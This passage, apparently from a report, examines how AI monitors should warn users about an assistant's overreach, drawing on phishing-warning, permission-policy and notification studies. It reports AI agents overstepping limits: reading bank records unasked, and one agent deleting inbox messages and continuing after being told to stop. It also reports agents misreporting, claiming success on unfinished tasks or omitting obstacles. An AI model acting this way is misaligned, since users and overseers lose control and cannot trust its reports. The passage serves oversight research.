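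At any of these points, a warning can be active, blocking the action until the user responds, or passive, like a banner. The difference matters more with an agent than with a website. A person who overlooks a banner on a website still has to click the bad link, but an assistant that isn't stopped could read all the transactions while the user is still reading the warning.

### Close to the dangerous step

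Phishing warnings seem to work better late than early. In the experiment by Greco and colleagues described earlier, warnings shown after people had read a suspicious email significantly reduced click-through.

For *How Johnny Experiences Phishing Warnings*, Pham, Lenzini and Pöhn interviewed 18 people in Luxembourg and showed them mock-ups of two warnings, one in the email inbox and one beside a fake LinkedIn login form. Some people who dismissed the inbox warning said they would not sign in once they saw the one beside the form. They could picture someone stealing their password but saw little harm in following a link. Others preferred the earlier warning because they did not want to visit a malicious site at all. The earlier warning also made some people uneasy about the browser extension that displayed it, because the extension was evidently reading their email.

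Position on the screen matters too. In *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is*, Petelka, Zou and Schaub (2019) asked 701 people to report whether the links worked in ten emails, shown in an imitation of Gmail. Three of the emails contained a phishing link, and some of the warnings appeared beside that link and showed its real address. In two versions the researchers also disabled the link in the email, so people had to click the address in the warning to continue.

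| Warning | Click-through on phishing links |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Banner above the email | 44% |
| Beside the link, always visible | 34% |
| Beside the link, appearing when the mouse pointed at it | 30% |
| Beside the link, always visible, original link disabled | 16% |
| Full page in the browser, after the click | 12% |
| Beside the link, appearing when the mouse pointed at it, original link disabled | 9% |

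People shown the banner apparently noticed it. They lingered over the phishing link and pointed at more links than people shown the other email warnings did, but they often clicked the phishing link anyway. Moving the warning to the link helped, and disabling the original link helped much more. Whether the warning popped up or was there from the start made no significant difference. Active warnings therefore seem to work because they block the user's action, and a message gains little from merely appearing at the right moment.

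The full-page warning is probably less effective than this table suggests. The participants' job was to find out whether links worked, and once they saw a page reporting a fake website, they had their answer and no reason to go further.

None of those warnings was false, but in a later experiment with 1,320 people, *Restricting the Link*, one of the four warnings each person saw was a mistake. Petelka and colleagues compared disabling the original link with making people wait two to five seconds before they could click. Disabling the link prevented more clicks than the delay, and using both prevented the most, but these restrictions also reduced clicks on the genuine link. People who had to wait were slightly more likely to click the genuine link and spent longer examining suspicious ones. A pause may therefore give people time to think, though some of them found it more annoying.

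Warnings that block the user may work best when they also give a reason. Buono, Desolda and colleagues (2023), in *Let warnings interrupt the interaction and explain*, tested interrupting warnings on 300 people and found that they gave better protection than existing designs. Explanations also helped people avoid discarding genuine emails that the system had wrongly flagged. This result is more encouraging than the Facebook false alarm described earlier, where people obeyed a mistaken explanation about as often as a correct one.

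A field experiment complicates the case for active warnings. In *Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions*, Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono (2025) sent fake phishing emails to staff at a large German university hospital and measured how many people started to use the fake login page. Explicit warning banners and delivery to the spam folder cut that number by 81% to 94%. Disabling links cut it by 61%, and an active warning page by only 44%. Timing was not the only difference, because the banners plainly labelled the email as suspect, while the page relied on nudges and a highlighted address. Still, interrupting people evidently does not make up for a weaker message.

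### Interrupting someone who is busy

People do badly when they attend to two things at once, an effect psychologists call dual-task interference. *More Harm Than Good?* (Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) examined how this affects people's responses to security messages. According to *Why We Disregard Security Warnings*, an article from the lead author's business school, BYU Marriott, 87% of people disregarded a message that appeared while they were transferring a confirmation code. People paid far more attention when the message appeared during a lull, such as after a video, while a page was loading or after they had finished with a website.

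The Register (2016) reports that brain scans also showed significantly more activity in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, when messages arrived while people were less engaged. People were apparently processing those messages more fully, although the 87% figure is more useful to a designer than the scans.

Interruption can also make people accept things they should refuse. Williams had people memorise items while fake and genuine update messages appeared on screen. They were more likely to accept the fake messages during the memory task than after it. Milena Head's team at McMaster University likewise found that multitasking made people worse at detecting phishing, and that simple cues improved detection considerably (described in Lawson, 2025, *Why our brains miss red flags about phishing*).

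Busy people may ignore a warning or accept a fraudulent request because doing so is the quickest way back to what they were doing. If so, interrupting them with a permission prompt is riskier than interrupting them with a warning. For example, a user who is copying a booking code when "Allow the assistant to open your bank's website?" appears can dismiss the question by clicking "Allow".

With the invented numbers used earlier, the threshold for showing a bare alert was about 21 minutes. If bad timing halves the number of people an alert stops, whether the alert is true or false, the threshold rises to about 28 minutes. If the user also needs a minute to pick up the interrupted task, it rises to about 47 minutes.

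A browser often can't wait for a better moment to warn, because the user is already on the phishing page and typing a password. An AI monitor could instead block the assistant without interrupting the user. For example, it could hold the assistant at the bank's website, let the hotel search continue, and warn the user a minute or two later, once they have submitted the passport form. Holding up the assistant could be a problem if a fare expires in the meantime, and the approach works only if the monitor can really stop the assistant. No experiment described here tested it, but it would avoid the conflict between acting in time and waiting for a good moment to interrupt, which the makers of browser warnings could not avoid.

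Waiting too long to warn is also a mistake. Facebook uses software that searches its programmers' code for bugs. Programmers fixed about 70% of the reported bugs when the reports appeared as comments during review of a change, but none when they received them as a list outside their ordinary work. This was one company's experience, not a controlled experiment. A programmer whose change is under review remembers the code and expects comments on it, while someone given a list has to work out what each item refers to and whether it is still their problem.

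Jenkins's lulls and Facebook's reviews are compatible because in both, people had a moment to spare but had not yet moved on. A weekly email listing "three possible overreaches by your travel assistant" would probably work no better than Facebook's list, even if every item was correct.

### Training as an early warning

Phishing training is a warning given long before the danger. Many organisations now send employees fake phishing emails and show a lesson to anyone who clicks. The lesson comes too late to prevent that click, and the next phishing email may not arrive for months.

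The large field studies give little reason to rely on this training. In the company studied by Lain and colleagues, employees assigned to the training page clicked on fake emails more often than the rest. Tolsdorf and colleagues report that clicking increased during an eight-month study of about 19,000 American health workers (Ho and colleagues, 2025). They also cite an older analysis of six American hospitals in which clicking declined. These trends are hard to interpret because some fake emails are more convincing than others.

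Only people who click on a fake email get the lesson, so it is hard to separate the lesson's effect from differences between people who click and people who don't. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem using records of 19,341 employees from 17 fake email campaigns at an American university between 2016 and 2020. Employees who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Most of that 11-point gap came from lasting differences between employees. After adjusting for those differences and for earlier clicks and training, the paper estimates that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

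On average, the lesson did not make clickers more careful. It did not necessarily make them less careful, because everyone who clicked also saw a lesson, so we can't tell from the records what would have happened after a click without one. The effect was stronger when the next email used similar tricks, which is when a lesson should help most.

The tendency to click again largely disappeared after lesson pages that discussed the emotions and mental shortcuts that phishing exploits, or that urged people to report suspicious emails. It grew slightly after pages that marked the clues in a copy of the email. PhishXplain's warnings also marked clues and helped people, but the test came only minutes later, so the delay may matter. The findings about page design are tentative because they come from only 17 campaigns.

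People who engaged with the lesson were more likely to click again than people who closed it. Hydari and colleagues suggest that a mistake with no consequences can embolden people. Lain similarly suggests that training gave employees a false sense of protection.

Bender, Horn and colleagues, however, tested feedback given immediately after a click on about 11,000 employees of a large American company, and concluded that it improved security. But fake attacks upset people. Of 530 hospital employees who fell for one of Tolsdorf's emails and answered a survey, 60% said they were at least moderately scared and 41% felt shame. That is another reason to get users' consent before testing them with fake requests from an AI agent.

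A tutorial on overreach, shown when someone first installs the travel assistant, would face the same difficulty, because the user would have to remember it weeks later and recognise the situation in time. An early warning is more promising if the user can act on it at once, for example by logging out of their bank account or forbidding the assistant to open it.

### Rules set in advance

Many agents let users set standing rules of this kind, and a person choosing a rule is not in the middle of another task. But people with such rules let more overreach through in an experiment published in August 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were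 necessary for the user's requests and seven were overreach. In one of the seven, which was almost identical to the running example, the assistant tried to read recent bank transactions to help with a trip budget.

Participants used one of three systems:

- **Approval of every action.** The assistant asked before each of the 18 actions.
- **Model review.** An AI model let eight harmless actions through and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach.
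- **Standing rules.** Before the day began, users chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

All the prompts described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount. They did not show whether the user had asked for the action, so they were permission prompts rather than warnings.

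| | Approval of every action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than model review, but that difference was no longer reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most of the necessary actions went ahead under all three systems. Rules cut the number of prompts but did not reliably save time over 18 actions once the time spent setting them was included.

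The rules did little because people rarely used them to decide anything. Of the 140 rules, people set 114 to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". The "ask" rules produced 199 prompts about overreach, and people approved 133 of them. Only 15 cases of overreach ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The table shows how often people approved each action when a prompt appeared.

| Overreach | Approval of every action | Model review | Standing rules |
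|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

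The last column exaggerates the difference because it leaves out people who chose "never". For private information, ten of the 35 people chose "never" and two chose "allow". Fifteen of the other 23 approved the bank prompt, so the assistant read the transactions of 17 of the 35 people (49%). That is closer to the 35% in the group that approved every action, but still higher. The overall figures for blocked overreach count everyone, so this omission does not affect them.

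Yan points out that the experiment can't show why people with rules approved more, because the systems differed in several ways at once. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel that they had already taken care of safety. People reported a high sense of control under all three systems, including the one that protected them least.

"Overreach" here means that the action went beyond the assigned task, and people may have been glad of some of it. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, which is hard to describe as a mistake. The pattern holds without that action. People approved 32% of the remaining overreach when they had to approve everything, 40% with model review and 61% with standing rules.

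Claude Code's 93% acceptance figure does not separate necessary actions from overreach. Users in the group asked to approve every action accepted 94% of necessary actions and 40% of overreach. They spent about eight seconds on each prompt and showed real judgement. But they saw only 18 prompts in one short session, and more than a third concerned overreach. People who see such prompts every day, with overreach in perhaps one of a thousand, could easily do worse.

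The most important result for AI monitors came from model review. The model caught every case of overreach and prompted the user at the right moment, but people still approved nearly half of these actions. They saw what the assistant was trying to do but not why the model had stopped it. Adding "You did not ask for this" to the prompt might have reduced approvals, and would be simple to test.

The study lasted only about 11 minutes and used an imaginary bank account. Assignment was also partly non-random, because after the first 100 submissions Yan recruited only for the standing-rules group. The later recruits did not create the difference between rules and approval of every action, which was 25.0 points among the 94 usable participants from the random stage. But only 16 of those 94 had set rules, and the margin of error is wide (9.8 to 40.2 points).

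Early decisions could still have helped, because a "never" rule for private information would have blocked both attempts to read private data without blocking anything the user needed. People may have avoided the rule because they could not foresee what else it would block. Yan suggests showing people examples of the actions they would have to decide on under an "ask" rule, and offering narrower rules based on their past decisions. For the travel assistant, "never open my bank" is easier to accept than "never access private information", which could also stop the assistant from finding a passport number in an email.

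A rule also protects the user only if software applies it correctly. Yan built a program that sorts an agent's tools into categories. In a simulation with "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly blocked 4%. An instruction to the agent may not stop it either. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop.

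### Reminders by the clock

Some warnings appear at fixed times, regardless of what the system does. In 2025 New York and California passed laws on companion chatbots, AI systems designed to maintain a relationship with a user over many conversations. New York's law requires operators to tell every user that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though it need not appear there more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. California's law, SB 243, sets the same three-hour interval for users the operator knows are minors. Its reminder must tell them to take a break and that the chatbot is artificially generated and not human.

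Timed warnings have some advantages over warnings triggered by a monitor. They don't depend on detection, so they can't miss a case because of a detection error, and the statement that the chatbot is not human is always true. Long use is also part of the hazard that these laws address, because a teenager who has been talking to a chatbot for three hours may need a break whatever the conversation was about.

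But fixed intervals don't take account of what is happening in the conversation. Someone could talk to a chatbot for two hours and 50 minutes, grow more and more distressed, and leave before the three-hour reminder was due. Someone who talks for six hours may see the same sentence twice, and the evidence on habituation suggests that they would eventually stop reading it if it always looked the same. It is unclear how soon, because none of the studies described earlier tested reminders about chatbots.

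Both laws also require operators to have a procedure for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. This event-based message reaches fewer people and arrives when it could help, but it depends on the system recognising what the user means, so it can miss cases or raise false alarms.

The case for tying warnings to events is stronger for an agent that acts. Suppose the travel assistant overreaches in one action out of every 1,000. A reminder shown at an arbitrary point has about a one in 1,000 chance of coming just before an overreach. Warnings from the monitor described earlier were right 17% of the time, so they are about 170 times as likely to coincide with one.

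Timed warnings could still be useful for things that users forget. If someone gave the assistant access to their bank account to check a refund, then went to lunch without removing it, no suspicious event would trigger a warning, because the access was legitimate. Three hours later, a message could read, "The assistant can still open your bank account. Remove access?" It should appear only if the assistant still has access.

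## The source: an AI warning people about another AI

People who receive a clear, well-timed warning still have to decide whether to believe its source. When one AI system warns about another, the same company may have made both, or both may have learned from the same data and so make the same mistakes. They may also come from companies that compete for the same customers. A browser maker that warns about a phishing site has none of these connections to the criminals behind it.

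| Who made the monitor | Possible strength | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's own maker | Can see internal records that outsiders can't | Loses business if the assistant looks unsafe, and both systems may have the same blind spots |
| A competitor | Different training may catch different mistakes | Gains customers if users abandon the assistant |
| An independent organisation | Has no stake in sales | May see only part of what the assistant does, and may run its monitor on one of the makers' models |

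The user has to judge whether the monitor is competent, whether its maker has something to gain from the warning, and whether the accusation fits what they already think of the assistant. These judgments can conflict, because a monitor may be very good at spotting overreach and still belong to a company with a reason to exaggerate.

Researchers have tested AI-written warnings about phishing and AI verdicts on chatbot answers, but apparently not warnings in which one AI describes another's behaviour. Most of the evidence in this section therefore comes from related cases.

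### Why the assistant's own report is not enough

Outside monitors are needed because agents don't reliably report their own problems. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

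The problem affects more than one company's models. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on the model Qwen3.7-Plus through 361 tasks on a desktop computer. It did not fully complete 71 of them, but it ended 64 of those runs by reporting success, and 61 of those 64 reports named no obstacle. The agent could have declared failure at any point but never did, even though it often recorded trouble in its working notes, such as "Wait, I've been going in circles." Kumar and colleagues found no evidence that it was deceiving anyone on purpose.

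Users don't reliably catch such failures. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in ways that were easy to miss. They were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects, because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence. A travel assistant that quietly reads bank records would be even harder to catch, since the holiday it recommends may be good.

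### Whether the monitor is competent

A monitor's track record is the most useful thing to know about it, and people seem to respond to track records. In *A comparison of features in a crowdsourced phishing warning system*, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) asked 438 people to judge emails with help from a mock system that passed on other users' reports. They varied the number of reports, who had made them, how accurate the warnings were, and whether participants were told the accuracy rate. The warnings' accuracy had the most prominent effects on how well people judged the emails, whether they followed the warnings and how anxious they felt. This suggests that a monitor's makers should put making its warnings accurate ahead of making it seem authoritative.

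A confidence score on a single warning is a poor substitute for the monitor's track record. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), some people took a chatbot's percentage to be the chance that its answer was right, and others took it to be the proportion of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked. In the paper's experiment with 5,151 people, confidence and source labels slightly changed how people saw an answer, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. "Of this monitor's last 100 warnings, 17 were right" is harder to misread than "83% confident", though few companies would want to publish it.

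Current monitors could be much better. Sun, Yan and colleagues (*What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, 2026) gave eight models from five families the records of real programming sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The models had to identify the decision that needed the user's attention. They scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1. Organising the record into linked pieces of evidence raised the scores of seven of the eight, but the highest score was still only 0.52. Newer models may well do better.

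These scores don't show whether the eight models missed the same decisions, which affects how much a second monitor would help. Suppose two monitors each miss 17% of dangerous actions, as in the earlier example. If their misses are independent, both will miss only about 3%. If half of each monitor's misses are cases that neither can recognise, both will miss about 9%. Two copies of the same monitor with identical errors will still miss 17%.

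The value of agreement between monitors depends just as much on whether they make the same mistakes. When 1 action in 1,000 was dangerous, a warning from one monitor was true 17% of the time. If two such monitors made independent errors and both flagged an action, the warning would be true about 98% of the time. If they always made the same mistakes, the figure would stay at 17%. Real pairs will fall somewhere in between, and users can't tell where from the message "two AI monitors agree".

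A thousand advisories from copies of one AI monitor amount to a single opinion. Crowds of people have a milder version of this problem. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports of suspicious emails could detect phishing quickly, and kept doing so over a long period. But on PhishTank, a website where volunteers report and vote on phishing sites, a few users took part thousands of times and most only a handful of times. Virus Bulletin's *How wise are crowds when assessing phishing websites?* (2008) points out that one very active user can therefore affect the accuracy of the whole system.

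A monitor that works differently from the agent can avoid sharing its blind spots. Kumar and colleagues' alarm uses no language model and instead tracks signs such as repeated actions, unusually long output and unexpected changes on the screen. At one setting it caught 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and raised a false alarm on 6.6% of successful runs. But it was weak on failures that happened quickly and quietly, as a failure while reading a page of bank transactions probably would.

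### Whether its maker is disinterested

A conflict of interest affects the credibility of warnings and silence in opposite ways. A warning from a company's monitor about the company's own assistant is more believable than usual because it harms the company, but silence from that monitor is less reassuring. When the monitor belongs to a competitor, users have more reason to doubt a warning and less reason to doubt silence.

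The following numbers are invented to show how much this could matter. If a competitor tuned the example monitor to flag three times as many harmless actions, the share of true warnings would fall from 17% to about 6%. If the assistant's maker tuned it to warn less often, so that it flagged 0.1% of harmless actions but missed 60% of dangerous ones, about 29% of its warnings would be true, and each would deserve more attention.

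Either company could, without lying, choose a warning threshold that suits its business and defend it as a reasonable balance between misses and interruptions. The bias would be hard to spot in any single warning, which is a good reason for someone outside both companies to measure the error rates. Stating who made the monitor would also help users, but it is unclear how much they would adjust for it. Nguyen and colleagues varied the source of human reports, which is quite different from varying the commercial interests behind an AI.

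### Accusing something the user trusts

Even a competent and honest monitor may fail to persuade someone who likes the assistant. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues studied the equivalent problem with websites in *Your Reputation Precedes You* (2014), using 3,875,758 malware warnings shown in Chrome over four weeks. People clicked through 25.4% of warnings about sites they had visited before and 13.1% of warnings about new ones. The daily rate was fairly steady for new sites but ranged from 15.6% to 54.3% for familiar ones.

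Browsing history may reflect how much people want to visit a familiar site as well as how much they trust it. But a survey experiment by the same researchers points to trust. When they showed people a malware warning and asked what they would do, 37% of one group said they would continue to YouTube, compared with 3% for an unknown blog. Across all versions of the experiment, 34% expected continuing to YouTube to infect their computer, compared with 77% for the blog. Many reasoned that a site they used every day couldn't be dangerous, so the warning had to be a mistake. They didn't realise that attackers can temporarily take over a reputable site.

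This predicts that people will resist warnings about a trusted assistant more than warnings about a new one, and that their response will be harder to forecast. Research on chatbots is consistent with this. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more did better when its answer was right and worse when it was wrong.

Some of this resistance is reasonable, because a good record is evidence, but it is weaker evidence than it feels. The good hotels are evidence of the assistant's skill at finding hotels and don't show whether it overreached. At the earlier figures of 50 actions per trip and one overreach per 1,000 actions, four trips would pass without any overreach 82% of the time, so four good holidays barely help distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from zero. The user also would not have noticed an overreach that only involved reading.

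Almuhimedi and colleagues recommend a special warning for reputable sites that acknowledges the site is usually safe but stresses that something is currently wrong. The monitor could write, "This assistant has stayed within your requests on four trips. It is now about to read your bank transactions, which you did not ask for." The user would not have to decide that the assistant had been bad all along. The idea is sensible but unproven. Chrome's warning already told people that a site they had visited safely could now infect their computer, and the researchers couldn't tell whether people had missed that sentence or found it unconvincing.

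### Judging one AI with help from another

In the experiments closest to an AI advisory, people judge an AI's output with the help of an AI critic. CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to find faults in ChatGPT's code, beat individual people in 2024, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone. In another 2024 study, by Khan and colleagues, judges became more likely to agree with an AI adviser as the adviser became more capable, even though it argued for a wrong answer half the time. People can sometimes do better than a weak critic. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people who reviewed a small model's critiques of exam mathematics were right 56% of the time, about nine percentage points more often than the critiques.

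*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) separated the cases in which the critic was right from those in which it was wrong. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, which built the critic, an AI fact-checker, and applied it to sentences by its own chatbot, Gemini. The checker searched the web, selected quotations, and gave its reasoning and a verdict. Different groups of people saw different parts of this output before judging the sentence themselves. The table covers the 280 sentences about which the checker was least sure, of which it judged 60.5% correctly.

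| What people saw | Accuracy when the checker was right | Accuracy when the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the checker | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

The checker's full output helped people most when the checker was right but misled them when it was wrong, so it brought no significant improvement overall. Quotations and search results helped people when the checker was right and did not mislead them when it was wrong. Showing two opposing sets of arguments made no difference either way, perhaps because people ignored them.

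A monitor can't withhold its verdict completely, because people will infer from the interruption that something may be wrong. But it can show the request beside the action without arguing confidently that the action is improper. This layout is close to the evidence-only condition, but it may not work as well, since Jain's participants were paid to check facts and had time to do it.

Across all 1,918 sentences, the checker was right 87.7% of the time and an unaided person 75.1%, so most people would have done better to copy it. The most accurate method, at 91.3%, accepted the checker's verdict when the checker was confident and otherwise took the majority view of several people who had seen its evidence. A monitor could similarly block an action when it is nearly certain and ask the user when it isn't.

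The right kind of help also changed with experience. When the researchers returned to the same pool of people, who were now more practised, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the hard sentences. The full output with a confidence score made them less accurate than people without help.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency to defer. In the study, 192 people answered hard questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and could consult a model they knew was usually right. They were 71% accurate, compared with 75% for the model alone. The half who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers did better than the others when the model was wrong, though not overall. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old, but a stronger model would give people more reason to defer.

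Their result is a further reason for an advisory to include the best innocent explanation, much as the counterfactual warnings described earlier do.

Expertise helps people catch an AI's errors, but only to a degree. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's verdicts on teaching videos, and some of the verdicts contained planted errors. The experts objected to 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct verdicts. The difference shows judgement, but they still missed more than half of the errors.

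### False accusations

A false advisory can do more damage than a false alert about one action because it describes how the assistant behaves in general. The false alert wastes a few minutes of the user's time, but the false advisory may lead users to give up a tool that was working well for them, and its maker may lose customers over something the assistant never did. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 577 people in which those who saw an AI make more errors used it less. Participants saw the errors for themselves, so merely reading about errors could have a smaller effect.

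A monitor that states a false accusation as fact also risks its own reputation. Warren's interviewees didn't much mind a correct answer marked as low-confidence, but they reacted strongly to the idea of a wrong answer marked as high-confidence. One said he would "probably not use AI again."

An advisory should therefore carry enough evidence for someone else to check it. The monitor in the travel example might publish this:

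> In 3 of 40 bookings in November, version 2.1 of this assistant opened bank records without a request from the user. The log entries are attached. The assistant's maker disputes one case. The company behind this monitor sells a competing assistant.

The version and date matter because an update may fix the problem. The count keeps readers from assuming the assistant does this on every booking, although with only 40 bookings the true rate could be from about 2% to 20%. Log entries let the maker or an outside expert find a mistake, such as overlooking a request the user made in an earlier conversation. Few users will open the log, but they benefit if someone else does.

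The maker should also have a chance to reply. When the assistant is seconds away from reading the transactions, there is no time for a reply, so the monitor should block the action and let the user decide. An advisory about past behaviour can usually wait a few days for an answer, but if the behaviour is still causing harm, the monitor's operator should publish at once and add the reply later.

The accused company's reply is not neutral either, and other people's reactions may matter more. On 4 February 2013, Chrome displayed malware warnings on several major news sites because attackers had compromised the homepage of NetSeer, an advertising network the sites used. NetSeer called the warning a "false alarm", news outlets repeated this, and people clicked through 15% of malware warnings that day. Five days later, when a similar incident affected YouTube and other popular sites, the press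 urged people to heed the warning, and click-through fell to 8%. Almuhimedi and colleagues treat the comparison as an anecdote. Since the rate was also 15% just before and after the second incident, the denial may have had little effect, while outside support for the warning seems to have made people more careful.

This is a reason to let an independent body settle disputes over AI advisories. Otherwise users will see one company's AI accuse another's, followed by a denial, and will probably side with whichever product they already use.

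### What silence conveys

Suppose the monitor's operator publishes an advisory about one travel assistant, and a user switches to another that has none. The second assistant may have passed the same checks, or nobody may have checked it.

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed that people tend to take the absence of a warning as a sign that something is accurate. In their first experiment, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 24 news headlines, half of them false. Some people saw a "disputed" label on half the false headlines. Compared with people who saw no labels, they believed the labelled headlines slightly less and the unlabelled ones, both true and false, slightly more. This side effect was about a third as large as the label's intended effect.

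In a second experiment, researchers asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing, and used a much more obvious red stamp reading "FALSE". They told participants that fact-checkers had examined three-quarters of the headlines.

| Labels in use | Would share a false headline stamped "FALSE" | Would share a false headline with no stamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.8% |
| "FALSE" on three-quarters of false headlines | 16.1% | 36.2% |

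The stamps were still worthwhile, because they cut the average sharing rate for all false headlines from 29.8% to about 21%. But if both effects stayed the same size, stamping fewer than about a third of the false headlines would increase sharing overall. The effects would probably shrink as checks became rarer, since people who know that checks are rare have less reason to infer anything from a missing stamp. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the inference is "actually perfectly rational", because a missing label could mean either that a story had passed or that nobody had checked it.

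We can calculate how much a monitor's silence should reassure a user. Let b be the base rate and m the miss rate, as before, and let c be the share of actions that the monitor checks. When false alarms are rare, the chance that an unflagged action is dangerous is roughly:

b × [1 − c(1 − m)]

With a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and a miss rate of 17%, silence from the monitor lowers the risk to about 1 in 5,900 if it checks everything the assistant does. If it checks half of the assistant's actions, the risk is about 1 in 1,700. If it checks a tenth, the risk is about 1 in 1,100, barely below the base rate. A user who doesn't know c, the share of actions checked, can't tell which of these risks applies.

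As a remedy, the researchers in the headline experiment also stamped "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines. The extra willingness to share unstamped headlines disappeared and even slightly reversed, because people could now see that a headline without a stamp had not been checked.

Publishers of advisories about AI assistants could likewise list every assistant as "overreach found", "none found" or "not checked". Labelling an assistant "none found" takes more care than labelling a headline "TRUE", because the assistant can change with its next update while a true headline stays true. "None found" is also a weaker claim, since an assistant that behaved well in all 40 test bookings could still overreach in as many as 7% of bookings. So the entry should give the version, the date and the number of test bookings, as an accusation would.

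## The recipient: users, supervisors and organisations

Developers, users and supervisors need different messages about the same event because each can respond to it differently. A public listing of "overreach found" reaches everyone who looks up the travel assistant, but only its developers can repair the assistant. Users can stop it from reading their own bank transactions. A supervisor, such as the security team of a company that provides the assistant to its staff, can search the logs for similar cases and suspend the assistant.

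| Recipient | What they can do | Message |
|---|---|---|
| User | Stop this action | "The assistant is about to read your bank transactions, which you did not ask for. Keep it out?" |
| Supervisor | Investigate and suspend the assistant | "The assistant opened bank records without a request in 3 of 40 staff bookings in November. See the attached logs." |
| Developer | Repair the cause | "Version 2.1 opens any bank tab when a request mentions price. Follow the attached steps to reproduce this." |

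The message to the user has to arrive within seconds. The message to the developers can take days, but their repair protects every user. Neither message would help the other recipient, because a user can't use steps for reproducing a fault, and emailing the user's warning to the developers won't keep tonight's transactions private.

### When the recipient cannot fix the problem

Of the warnings whose effects have been measured, security notifications are the closest precedent for advisories about AI systems. They tell people that their computers are open to attack. Researchers scan the internet for a known fault, warn some of the owners, and scan again to see who has repaired it. A control group that gets no warning shows how many owners would have repaired the fault anyway.

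*Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016) describes an experiment on warning website owners about flaws, covering 44,790 websites. Some sites had a flaw that often came from another company's code, which the site's owner could not edit. Nine sites shared one such flaw, and all nine became safe on the same day, when someone repaired the shared code. The owners could only have passed a warning on, however well it was written.

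Relying on people to pass a warning on is risky. Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, sent some warnings straight to the contact listed for each network and others through national computer emergency response teams, which coordinate responses to security problems. Two days after warnings about badly configured firewalls, 9.8% of contacts who received a detailed email directly had repaired at least one machine, compared with 3.1% when the warnings went through national teams and 1.4% when the American team was supposed to distribute them. The last group did no better than the control group, and the researchers suspect that the American team never forwarded the warnings. In the 2016 website experiment, 18 national teams acknowledged the researchers' emails, but ten never opened a report.

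People who can't repair a fault may still be able to put pressure on someone who can. Cetin, Gañán and colleagues (2017), in *Make Notifications Great Again*, tested this with nameservers, the computers that translate a website's name into a numeric address. The fault let attackers redirect a site's visitors or email. One group of warnings went to the nameserver operators, who could repair it. Another went to the website owners, who had more to lose and could complain as paying customers. A third went to the operators of the networks that the nameservers were on.

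| Who received the warning | First emails that bounced | Repaired within 13 days, if reached | Repaired without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nameserver operators | 69% | 12% | 4% |
| Website owners | 40% | 7% | 4% |
| Network operators | 9% | 7% | 2% |

Among the people the researchers reached, those with direct control of the fault were the most likely to repair it. After 19 days, 16% of nameserver operators had done so, compared with 11% where the website owners got the warning. But nameserver operators were the hardest to reach. Allowing for bounced emails, warning network operators probably produced at least as many extra repairs per 100 contacts as warning nameserver operators. Half of the warnings also linked to a live demonstration of the fault, which made no significant difference.

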